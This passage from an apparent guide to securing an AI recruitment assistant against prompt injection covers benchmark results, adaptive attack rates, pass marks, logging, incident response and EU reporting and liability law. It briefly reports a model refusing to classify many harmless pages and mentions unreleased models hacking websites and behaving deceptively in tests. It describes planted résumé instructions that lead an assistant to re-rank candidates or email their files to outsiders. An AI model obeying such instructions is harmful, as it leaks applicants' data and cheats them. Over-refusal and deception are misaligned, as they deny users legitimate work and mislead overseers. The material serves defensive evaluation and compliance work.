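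Lists also go out of date. *BrowseSafe++* sorted real injections by type, position on the page and goal, and had found 481 combinations by the end of 2025. The count had reached 614 by 21 September 2026, so a list completed at the end of 2025 would have lacked more than a fifth of them.

### BrowseSafe++ as a worked study

Researchers at Perplexity, which makes a browser agent, and two American universities published *BrowseSafe++* in October 2026. It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in a pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't score well just by recognising the topics that attackers favour. About five in six of the injections came from real websites. But the researchers started from pages that a classifier or a set of search patterns had flagged, so the collection lacks attacks that neither recognised.

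Agents read web pages in different forms, and the benchmark provides four of them for every page: HTML, Markdown (a simplified text format), the accessibility tree (the outline browsers give to screen readers) and a screenshot. The table shows how often detectors flagged clean pages in the three text forms.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
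| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.3% | 21.0% | 27.6% |

The researchers trained BrowseSafe-Guard, their own small detector, on other pairs from the same collection, which gives it an advantage here. Opus 5.5 raised few false alarms but missed about a fifth of the attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify many pages, including 18% of the clean ones in HTML. Its false-positive rate on HTML was 6.5% for the pages it classified, but 23.6% if each refusal counts as an alarm. Testers need to decide beforehand how to count refusals, because a recruiter loses a legitimate résumé whether the assistant refuses to read it or wrongly flags it.

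The view also affected which attacks the models caught. For three types of attack, detection rates were 14 to 16 percentage points lower in Markdown, even though every view contained the full injection. The recruitment assistant's testers should therefore test with the text that its own software extracts from résumés, and include scans if the assistant accepts them.

In the static part of the attack test, each of seven agents encountered the original injection once. In the adaptive part, a model revised the injection after each failure, up to 64 attempts in total. The user's task, the rest of the page and the definition of success stayed the same. For four of the agents, the table gives the share of 1,024 tasks in which the attack succeeded. The last two columns split the adaptive results by the attacker's goal.

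| Agent | Original injection, one attempt | Adaptive, up to 64 attempts | Goal: change the answer | Goal: change files, messages or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

A buyer who had only the static results would have chosen Kimi K2 over Sonnet 5, although Kimi K2 was the easiest of the seven to attack adaptively. The last two columns matter for recruitment because an applicant who wants a better ranking only has to change the model's answer. Some of the rise came from the extra attempts rather than the revisions. The researchers did not run the adaptive test on the newer models in their detection test, such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

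They also repeated the adaptive test with BrowseSafe-Guard protecting another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, yet adaptive attacks succeeded on 84.2% of tasks, compared with 93.6% without the detector. It helped more against a less persistent attacker, reducing success within eight attempts from 78.9% to 60.4%. The agent's completion rate on clean pages fell from 97.9% to 91.2%, the kind of loss of performance that step 6 should measure.

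### Results for recent models

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. The table shows the results from Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. The safeguards are probes that check tool results for injections. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that checks actions.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios breached without safeguards | With safeguards |
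|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 31 of 40 (9.3% of attempts) | 18 of 40 (2.1%) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 (56.9%) | 36 of 40 (12.8%) |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 2 of 14 (0.07%) | 2 of 14 (0.07%) |
| Browsing | 10 | 10 of 110 (2.6%) | 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios but different versions of an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. The newer version had trained for longer on more varied attacks, and its success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 5 without safeguards was 90.9%, up from 2.7% for the older version. Opus 5 had looked safer than Fable 5.1 but now looked less safe. Talluri describes similar reversals in the rankings of image models when researchers introduce new attacks. The browser test is less demanding than it looks because the testers developed its attacks against an older model, Opus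 4.7.

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark, built with the British and American government AI institutes, of 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic chose which results to publish, but the comparison excludes models that the competitions had targeted, which would have been at a disadvantage.

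OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the second score is the share of attacks resisted, about 29 in 1,000 indirect attacks succeeded. A buyer can't compare that with Gray Swan's figures without knowing the attacks used and the number of attempts. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its benchmark of office tasks, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have breached Gemini 4 Carbon, which belongs to Google's newest generation. A perfect score for that model on another benchmark may therefore be due more to weak attacks than to the model's defences.

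Results also differ between uses of the same model. The news site VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards, and 78.6% of attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt. In June 2026 VentureBeat found that Anthropic was unusual in publishing separate results for each setting. None of these settings involves résumé screening, so the software company can use system cards to choose a model but still has to test the assistant.

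### When to test again

A new version of a model is not necessarily safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections than before. It also reports that the card disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contained comparable regressions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but Opus 5.5 is the successor to Opus 5, not Mythos 5. The Fable 5.1 figures are already a version old, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade on 9 November.

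The model that answers may not be the one the customer selected, because Anthropic's software diverts some requests, such as those that look like hacking, to an older model. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that every successful attack was on one of these diverted requests, and none was on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the diverted requests may have carried the more dangerous attacks.

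Settings can change without testers noticing. Gray Swan discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used the models' extended reasoning, because a default setting had changed. Testers should record the model version, settings, system prompt, tools and safeguards with every result.

The software company can rerun its saved attacks automatically after every change, including small edits to the system prompt. A new model or tool justifies a new round of adaptive testing. The company should hide some attacks from the developers so that they can't tune the defences to those attacks.

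### What repeated attempts add up to

The formula for repeated extraction attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also applies to injection if the attempts are independent. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For the 50 injected documents that the recruitment assistant might receive each month, the chance is about 39%.

Repeated attack attempts are not independent in practice. In a Gray Swan test covered by The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. One likely reason is that some scenarios are easy to attack and others almost impossible, so trying the hard ones again rarely helps.

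An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts. In the BrowseSafe++ test, the formula predicts that 64 attempts would succeed on 27% of tasks for GPT-5.5, but the adaptive attacks succeeded on 65%. For Sonnet 5, the attacks did worse than predicted, succeeding on 31% of tasks instead of 73%. A tester therefore has to measure success at the number of attempts that matters, because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate alone.

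### What a result of zero proves

A test with no successful attacks does not show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the result supports only an upper bound of about 1% on the attack success rate. One success would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

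Attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, a result compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. The Decoder wrote, after this result, that Opus 5 might have solved browser-based prompt injection. For Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in none of 110 scenarios, which gives a bound of 2.7%. Each of the 110 scenarios had ten attempts, but attempts within one scenario are related, so counting them as 1,100 trials would give a bound that is too low. For the same reason, 300 copies of one injected résumé are much weaker evidence than 300 different résumés with different instructions.

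The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. For Opus 4.6, 200 attempts in a coding environment failed, but more than one in six single attempts in the graphical interface succeeded.

### What rate would be acceptable for the recruitment assistant

The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on the harm they would cause. Suppose the assistant receives 600 injected résumés a year and the employer will tolerate, on average, one unfair promotion in the ranking. Then at most one attempt in 600, or 0.17%, may succeed. To support that figure, the software company would need about 1,800 varied trials with no successful attack, which an automated test can run.

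A leak of candidates' files is much worse, and the employer might accept only a 1% chance of one in a year. If all 600 injections aimed at the files, the success rate could be no higher than 0.0017% per attempt, and supporting that figure would take about 179,000 trials without a success. If only 12 did, about 3,600 trials would be enough, but the result would still not cover new kinds of attack. The employer therefore has to remove any tool that could email the database to a stranger, and then test that the restriction works.

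These pass marks would be reasonable:

| Outcome | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Data reaches an unapproved address | No successes, with software outside the model blocking every such address |
| Another candidate's details appear in a reply or draft | No successes, and a fix and full retest after any failure |
| An injection improves a candidate's rank | At most 0.17% per attempt, at 95% confidence |
| The detector flags harmless résumés | At most 0.1%, or about 50 a month |
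| The assistant completes ordinary tasks | No more than two percentage points below its rate without the defences |

An assistant that lets a model compare whole résumés may not be able to meet the ranking mark, given how often adaptive attacks changed agents' answers in BrowseSafe++. If so, the employer could have ordinary software rank candidates by fixed fields, or use the assistant only to summarise candidates a recruiter has already chosen.

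The software company has to set pass marks for the product it sells, but it doesn't know which tools an employer will connect or how many people will apply. The employer should therefore decide what is acceptable for its own use. The senior manager responsible for hiring should make that decision, with advice from security staff and the data protection officer. The officer can speak for the applicants, who would suffer most of the harm but have no say in the decision. The team that built or installed the assistant should supply the figures but not set the marks, because it usually has a launch date to meet. If the assistant fails, the manager can remove a tool or narrow the assistant's use and order another test, but should not relax the mark to fit the result.

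## Monitoring, responding and reporting

An assistant that barely meets the pass mark for ranking attacks would still let through about one unfair promotion a year. The employer can find that promotion, and learn what else the attacker did, only if the application recorded what the model read and did.

### What to log

David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. For the recruitment assistant, the log of each session would include these records:

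| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The full context and the reply | What the model read and answered |
| Each retrieved document, with its source and the time | Which document carried the instruction |
| Each tool call, its result and any refusal | What the assistant did and where it sent data |
| Detector scores and thresholds | Whether a detector missed the attack or somebody ignored an alert |
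| Versions of the model, system prompt, tools and detectors | Whether a recent change let the attack in |
| The recruiter's identity and approvals | Whose access rights the attacker gained |

Changes to the system prompt are easy to overlook, but deleting one sentence can weaken a defence as much as switching to a new model can. ETSI recommends keeping an audit log of these changes but does not require it.

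CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard that went to enquiry in May 2026, would require AI systems to record events automatically throughout their life. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. If the assistant sent an email without the recruiter's approval, the missing approval would count as an event.

### When nobody kept the retrieved text

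Suppose the assistant reads 40 résumés in one session and then emails candidates' files to a stranger. The log contains the email and the 40 résumés' database numbers, but not the résumés' text. One applicant has since withdrawn, and the employer has deleted that applicant's file.

Investigators can see that data left the system, but they can't tell which résumé caused it or whether the assistant made a mistake. They also can't search for the same instruction elsewhere, so if recruiters opened each of the 40 résumés in 15 sessions, investigators have up to 600 sessions to check instead of 15. The software company can't test its repair against the real attack either. Web pages cause the same problem more often, because their owners can change them at any time.

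The application should save the text exactly as the model received it, along with the original file. At 6 kilobytes each, the text of 50,000 documents a month takes up only about 300 megabytes. The application can store each version of the text once and record only its fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, in the session logs.

### Full logs and data minimisation

The GDPR allows organisations to keep only the personal data they need, for only as long as they need it. A complete log is in effect a second candidate database, and may include people whose files the employer has deleted. It is also an attractive target for thieves.

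Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. This duty covers records of events, so it does not clearly require anyone to keep the full text of every résumé. CEN's draft would extend retention where harm is irreversible, until someone can identify and attribute the harm. An applicant who lost a job to someone who cheated may well have suffered irreversible harm, and it might take a year for anyone to notice.

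These periods would be a reasonable compromise for the recruitment assistant:

| Material | Keep for |
|---|---|
| Event records: fingerprints, tool calls, destinations, scores and versions | 12 months |
| Full text that the model read or wrote | As long as the source document is in the database, plus 90 days |
| Anything connected with an alert | Until the investigation and any legal claims end |

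The second row accounts for planted instructions that resurface when a recruiter opens an old résumé. After the text is gone, its fingerprint can still show which sessions read an identical copy, but it won't match a slightly altered one. An employer should treat the fingerprint as personal data for as long as the employer can link it to an applicant.

Security staff should be able to open the full text only for a specific incident and with a colleague's approval, and the system should record each time they do. Recruiters don't need access, and the assistant must not have it. The software should remove passwords and keys before writing to the log.

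### Signals to watch

David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. For example, the assistant might try to use a tool it doesn't have or search outside the open vacancy.

A monthly total of failed tool calls would hide the few that an attacker causes. If the assistant makes 20,000 tool calls a month and 0.5% fail for innocent reasons, three failures caused by an attacker are hard to notice among 100 others. The software should instead count failures for each document. If the assistant makes four calls while a résumé is in its context, the chance that at least three fail innocently is about one in two million, assuming that failures are independent. They often aren't, since a damaged file can cause several, so a cluster justifies checking the document but doesn't prove an attack.

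Job applicants never see these failures, but someone practising in a trial account may. Evidence of this practice is in the software company's logs, so the company has to monitor all customer accounts, including trial accounts.

Other signals are also worth an alert:

- The assistant tries to contact a new address, even if the software blocks it.
- It runs a search that no recruiter's request explains.
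- Several résumés contain the same hidden passage, or one applicant uploads many slightly different versions.
- Detector scores cluster just below the threshold.
- Someone or something opens a decoy candidate's file.

Each threshold depends on what is normal for the employer. A graduate recruitment season, for example, increases most of these counts without any attack.

### Responding in order

ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan for their AI system. For an injected résumé, the plan could have six steps:

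1. **Contain the attack.** Disable the tool that the attacker used and block the document. Copy the logs, the assistant's notes and its settings before anyone changes them. Closing the session is not enough, because another recruiter can open the same résumé.
2. **Find every session that read the same content.** Search for the document's fingerprint, then for distinctive phrases, since the attacker may have sent several versions. The software company should search its other customers' logs too.
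3. **Establish whether data left.** Check tool calls, outgoing web requests and the replies that recruiters saw. If the logs don't cover one of these routes, assume that data may have left through it.
4. **Clean what the application stored.** Delete the planted text from the database, search index and saved summaries. The assistant's notes may repeat the instruction in other words, so delete all the notes from affected sessions or restore a copy from before the first one. Recruiters should then redo any affected ranking.
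5. **Fix the cause.** Rejecting one applicant's text leaves the next attacker free to try again. If the assistant could email a stranger, remove that permission.
6. **Retest.** Replay the saved context against the repaired assistant, then try adaptive variations. Restore the tool only after it passes.

Investigators who use a language model to read the logs should give it no tools, because the logs contain the attack.

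Step 5 needs extra care once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. Article 73 requires a provider investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider can still disable a tool to stop a leak, but it should save a copy of the system first.

### The reporting deadlines

Five EU laws may require a report. The entries for the Cyber Resilience Act follow *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A CSIRT is a national computer security incident response team.

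| Law | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller to the data-protection authority | A personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer to its national CSIRT and ENISA | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | Warning in 24 hours and notification in 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available (vulnerability) or one month after the notification (incident) |
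| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisation to its CSIRT or national authority | A significant incident | Warning in 24 hours and notification in 72; final report one month after the notification |
| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firm to its regulator | A major technology incident | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 of becoming aware; second report 72 hours after the first; final report one month after the second |
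| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider to the market surveillance authority | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The GDPR also requires a processor to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller must tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A British employer has the same 72 hours to notify the ICO.

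The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. It also covers products put on sale before the rest of the Act applies, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). But Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, software that runs remotely for its users regularly falls outside the Act. This suggests that a browser-only recruitment assistant has no reporting duty under the Act, although the guidance isn't binding.

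For the recruitment assistant, the AI Act's deadline applies only from December 2027.

Most of these periods start when an organisation becomes aware of the incident. Orrick notes that the Commission interprets "becomes aware" in line with existing guidance on the GDPR and NIS2. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) explains that awareness requires an initial assessment with a reasonable degree of certainty. A detector's alert therefore doesn't establish awareness by itself, but an organisation that leaves alerts unread can't expect a regulator to accept the delay. The reporting platform doesn't record the moment of awareness, so the software company should record when it became aware and who made that judgement.

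### When an attempted injection is reportable

An attempted attack that has no effect normally does not have to be reported. If a filter removes a planted instruction at intake, or the model ignores it, nobody has gained access to data or altered it. The GDPR's definition of a breach requires an actual loss, alteration, disclosure or similar event. NIS2 likewise defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services. NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act allow voluntary reports of threats, and such a report could help others if the technique is new.

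The test for an actively exploited vulnerability is similar. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) repeats the legal definition, which requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. One successful theft would provide that evidence, unlike ten thousand blocked résumés.

A successful ranking attack is harder to classify:

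- **GDPR.** The attacker has altered personal data, so the employer should probably treat the attack as a breach. If a recruiter corrects the ranking before anyone relies on it, a risk to applicants is unlikely and the employer need not notify the authority. It must still document the breach. If the employer has already rejected people because of the ranking, it should notify.
- **Cyber Resilience Act.** Read literally, the definition could require a report within 24 hours each time an applicant cheats successfully. It makes more sense to treat the vulnerability as a specific flaw in the product, such as a filter that ignores one kind of hidden text. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and no fix exists for language models' general openness to injection.
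- **AI Act.** A serious incident includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A manipulated ranking might qualify if it led to unlawful discrimination, but an isolated change of a few places probably would not.

A leak to an outsider will usually be reportable under the GDPR. The implementing rules of NIS2 also count an incident at a cloud provider as significant if suspected malicious action compromises the confidentiality of data connected with its service. DORA's threshold is higher and depends largely on whether the incident affects a firm's critical services, so a leak of job applicants' files from a bank may not be a major incident.

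### A timeline for one leak

A résumé containing a prompt injection makes the recruitment assistant email 40 candidates' files to an outsider. At 09:00 on a Monday, the software company confirms that the files were sent. It disables the email tool at once and tells the employer at noon. The employer becomes aware at that point, so its deadlines start three hours later than the software company's.

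| Hours from discovery | Time | Who | What is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday 09:00 | Software company | Contain the attack and record the time |
| 3 | Monday 12:00 | Software company | The employer hears of the breach (GDPR, no fixed hour) |
| 12 | Monday 21:00 | Employer, if it is a bank that classified the incident as major at hour 8 | First DORA report |
| 24 | Tuesday 09:00 | Software company | Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act if the product includes an installed app, and under NIS2 if the company is a covered cloud provider |
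| 72 | Thursday 09:00 | Software company | Fuller notification under the same two laws |
| 75 | Thursday 12:00 | Employer | GDPR notification to the data-protection authority |
| 84 | Thursday 21:00 | The bank, if it filed its first report at hour 12 | Second DORA report |
| Day 15 | Tuesday, two weeks later | Software company | AI Act report, from December 2027, if the leak is a serious incident |
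| Day 16 | Wednesday, two weeks later | Software company | Final vulnerability report under the Cyber Resilience Act, if the fix was ready at hour 48 |
| About one month after each earlier report | | Software company; the bank | Final incident reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and DORA |

An employer covered by NIS2, such as a hospital, would have its own deadlines at hours 27 and 75 if the incident is significant for it. The employer should also tell the 40 candidates as soon as it can, because the theft of their contact details and salary histories probably puts them at high risk. To be safe, the employer can count its 72 hours from when the software company discovered the incident.

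Chatzitheodorou warns in *Four clocks, one incident* that the first report may become the official factual record against which regulators assess every later account. Here the software company reports first, on Tuesday, and the employer has to explain any differences on Thursday. The early warning should therefore separate confirmed facts from estimates. "At least 40 files" is safer than "40 files" while the search of other sessions continues. The two organisations should agree in their contract to exchange drafts, but neither should miss a deadline waiting for the other.

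The notification may also need to describe the attack, and for prompt injection, a copy of the planted text could be enough for someone to repeat it. Under the European Commission's delegated regulation, the CSIRT that receives a report may delay passing it to other countries' teams if its contents would let unskilled attackers build an exploit. The software company should ask for a delay if other customers still lack the fix.

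### Changes that the Digital Omnibus may bring

The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's proposal to simplify EU digital rules, would change breach reporting. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that under this position a controller would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

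The Commission proposed a single EU entry point for incident reports. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council prefers one in each country. A national entry point would also take NIS2 reports, so an organisation could file in one place, but the laws would keep their separate thresholds.

Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor endorsed both the higher GDPR threshold and the longer period in February 2026. The proposal could still change because the European Parliament has not yet adopted its position, which Cornelißen expects it to do in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that.

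In the example, the Council's version would move the employer's GDPR deadline from Thursday noon to Friday noon. The employer would probably still have to report the leak because of the risk to the candidates, but it would no longer have to report many smaller breaches. Until the change becomes law, the employer has to plan for the current 72-hour deadline and lower reporting threshold.

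## Judging whether the duty is met

An auditor, regulator or court has to decide whether the recruitment assistant's defences were good enough for the risk. No law requires the assistant to stop every attack, and European laws usually call the required standard "appropriate".

### What makes a defence appropriate

The EU's Court of Justice has already interpreted the word "appropriate" under the GDPR. In December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, it ruled that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate, and judges must examine both the measures and how the organisation applied them. Courts may well read Article 15 of the AI Act in a similar way once it applies.

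Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, expects the test to be whether a competent company in the same field would consider the measures suitable and sufficient. The answer depends first on the risk. An assistant that can email the whole candidate database needs much stronger defences than one that summarises a single résumé.

The state of the art also matters. If comparable companies have dealt with a risk, a provider that has not will probably fail the test. The standard rises as better defences become common. If nobody knows how to remove a risk, Teichmann thinks the provider can argue that it has reduced the risk as far as current technology allows. Nobody can make a language model immune to planted instructions, so a provider does not fail merely because its model can be fooled. But any developer can remove a model's access to an email tool,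 so a provider that leaves that access in place needs a good reason.

Article 32 of the GDPR lists cost as a factor, but Article 15 of the AI Act does not. Teichmann applies cost to Article 15 through a principle from safety engineering, under which a company must take a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is an interpretation, since the Act does not use the phrase "grossly disproportionate". Suppose the assistant drafts 3,000 emails a month. If it lost permission to send them, recruiters would need ten seconds to check the address and send each one, or about eight hours a month. That is hardly disproportionate to the risk of leaking every candidate's file.

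The provider also has to record its reasons. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires it to judge that the residual risk, which remains after all measures, is acceptable. Teichmann takes this to mean that the provider should be able to explain the judgement. The explanation is far more convincing if it is dated before an attack.

Finally, the assessor checks whether the measures worked as documented. Suppose the documentation gives a detection rate of 95% at a threshold of 0.5, but someone later raised the threshold to 0.9 to reduce false alarms. The documented rate then applies to a threshold the company no longer uses.

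### The evidence to ask for

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into 488 questions, 21 of them on Article 15(5). These ask, for example, which attackers the provider has identified, how often it runs automated penetration tests and whether its logs would support an investigation. Another asks about "white-fonting", which is hiding white text on a white page. Five more ask the provider to justify its measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, with one question for each function.

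The 21 questions make a good agenda for an audit, but they can't determine its outcome. To answer them, the provider has to choose a threshold for adequate cybersecurity and defend it, but the questions don't suggest one. None of them mentions prompt injection. The researchers developed the questions with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and have not yet evaluated them in user studies.

An assessor of the recruitment assistant should ask for this evidence:

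| Evidence | What it should show | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Map of text sources, data and tools | Who can write to the context, and the worst they could do | It omits tools that the employer connected later |
| Pass marks | Who set them, when and why | Their date is later than the test results |
| Test reports | The attacks, number of attempts, versions and false alarms | The testers used only a fixed list of known attacks |
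| Change records | Every new model, prompt or threshold, and the retest that followed | The model is newer than the latest test |
| Alert records | What staff did about each alert, and how soon | Staff closed hundreds of alerts within seconds |
| Incident exercise | Staff traced a planted résumé through the logs | A plan exists, but nobody has tried it |
| Supplier documents | What the model's developer disclosed and promised | They contain only general caveats |
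| Risk decision | Who accepted the remaining risk, and which alternatives they rejected | Nobody signed it |

The assessor should also see the defences tested. The company can put a harmless test instruction in a fictitious résumé, submit the résumé through the normal application form, and show how the filter handled it, what the logs recorded and how the staff responded.

### What certificates and vendors' claims do not prove

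A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used security standard, shows that a company has a system for managing information security. Teichmann suggests that following the standard might at first satisfy Article 15. That seems doubtful for prompt injection, because a company could earn the certificate without testing how its assistant handles a planted instruction.

The CE marking that high-risk systems will carry is the provider's own declaration that the system complies. Article 43(2) lets providers of recruitment systems assess their own systems in every case, although Teichmann writes that an outside body must assess a system if no harmonised standard exists.

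A certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme is stronger evidence. Under Article 42(2), a certified system is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only those the certificate covers. A certificate that covers only the servers hosting the assistant doesn't show how the assistant treats résumés.

Vendors' figures need similar care. Even when a vendor states the false-positive rate and test conditions, a claimed 99% detection rate describes only the detector. The buyer still has to find out what the assistant can do when the detector misses an attack.

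### Who is responsible for what

| Task | Model's developer | Software company (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the model resist planted instructions | Trains and tests it | Chooses the model and tests it in the assistant | Asks which model is in use |
| Designing and testing the defences | Supplies information and technical access | Has the main responsibility | Reads the results and follows the instructions for use |
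| Limiting tools and data | Usually has no part | Builds in limits and safe defaults | Decides what to connect |
| Logs and alerts | Monitors its own service | Records what the assistant did | Keeps the logs it controls and acts on alerts |
| Incidents | Helps to find the cause | Repairs the assistant and reports as provider | Stops the harm and reports as controller |

Contracts often leave gaps between these columns. According to the recruitment paper, a model's developer need only give downstream companies the high-level information in Annex XII of the AI Act. The fuller documentation in Annex XI goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. An authority could therefore know more about the model than the software company that has to prove the assistant complies.

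The Act's written agreement between supplier and provider is meant to fill this gap, but the AI Office had not yet published its voluntary model terms when the paper appeared in November 2026. A European group on public procurement and the Society for Computers and Law have drafted clauses that companies can adapt. If the developer still won't disclose how often its model follows planted instructions, the software company has to measure this itself or choose another model, because it remains legally responsible.

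Another gap arises if the developer updates a hosted model without notice, because the software company's test results are then for a model no longer in use. The contract should require the developer to give advance notice and to keep the old version available until the software company has finished retesting.

The employer can also create a gap by connecting a new tool. Suppose the software company tested the assistant without email, and the employer then gave it access to a mailbox. After a leak, each could blame the other. Their contract should specify who must approve and test a new connection, and the software should block the connection until that party has done both.

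### The dispute over a duty to detect

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that Article 15 sets general aims for robustness without metrics or acceptable thresholds, which burdens providers with interpreting them and invites arbitrary choices. They are writing about keeping performance stable when inputs change, but Article 15(5), which covers attacks, has no thresholds either.

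The objection is stronger for detection, because no detector reliably recognises planted instructions. A company that must have a detector may buy any product, file the certificate and do nothing more. This can happen under China's standard, because a service can pass its check on input monitoring with documents and logs alone.

The opposing argument is that security law has always required proportionate measures, not perfection. The Court of Justice took this view in the Bulgarian case, and Teichmann compares the AI Act's foreseeability test to negligence law. This approach can also be strict, since on Teichmann's reading a provider should not deploy a high-risk system if even state-of-the-art measures leave an unacceptable risk. Poor detection is then a reason to give the assistant less access, or not to use it at all.

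CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, mostly supports the second argument. It aims for "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" in line with the state of the art and offers no guarantee against every attack. It also weakens the claim that the duty is impossible to meet, because its definition allows detection to rely on system behaviour or "deviations from expected operation". A monitor that flags an unexplained database search therefore counts, even if nothing detected the instruction that caused it.

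The critics are right about consistency, however, because the draft's promise of "objective criteria" conflicts with the freedom it gives providers to justify alternatives. The draft's four guiding principles also omit the requirement to withhold a system that remains too dangerous, so a provider has to take that rule from Article 9 of the Act.

Tamponi and colleagues propose adding standards for particular uses, supported by shared benchmarks and a repository of good practice. A recruitment standard could specify what must stay stable (a candidate's rank), which alterations to test (such as hidden text and planted instructions) and how much change is acceptable. It could also require every vendor to report its detection rate at the same false-positive rate. Such a standard would make superficial compliance harder without requiring a perfect detector.

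### Enforcement so far

A search in early December 2026 found no fine, regulatory decision or final judgment based on prompt injection or data extraction from a language model. The search was not exhaustive, and settlements and minor decisions often go unpublished.

In the most prominent investigation, the US FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of a consumer-protection probe that it began in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Citing an unnamed source, Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The probe followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it is not mainly about attacks on customers' applications. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence,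 but the request for both safeguards and marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies promised with what they did.

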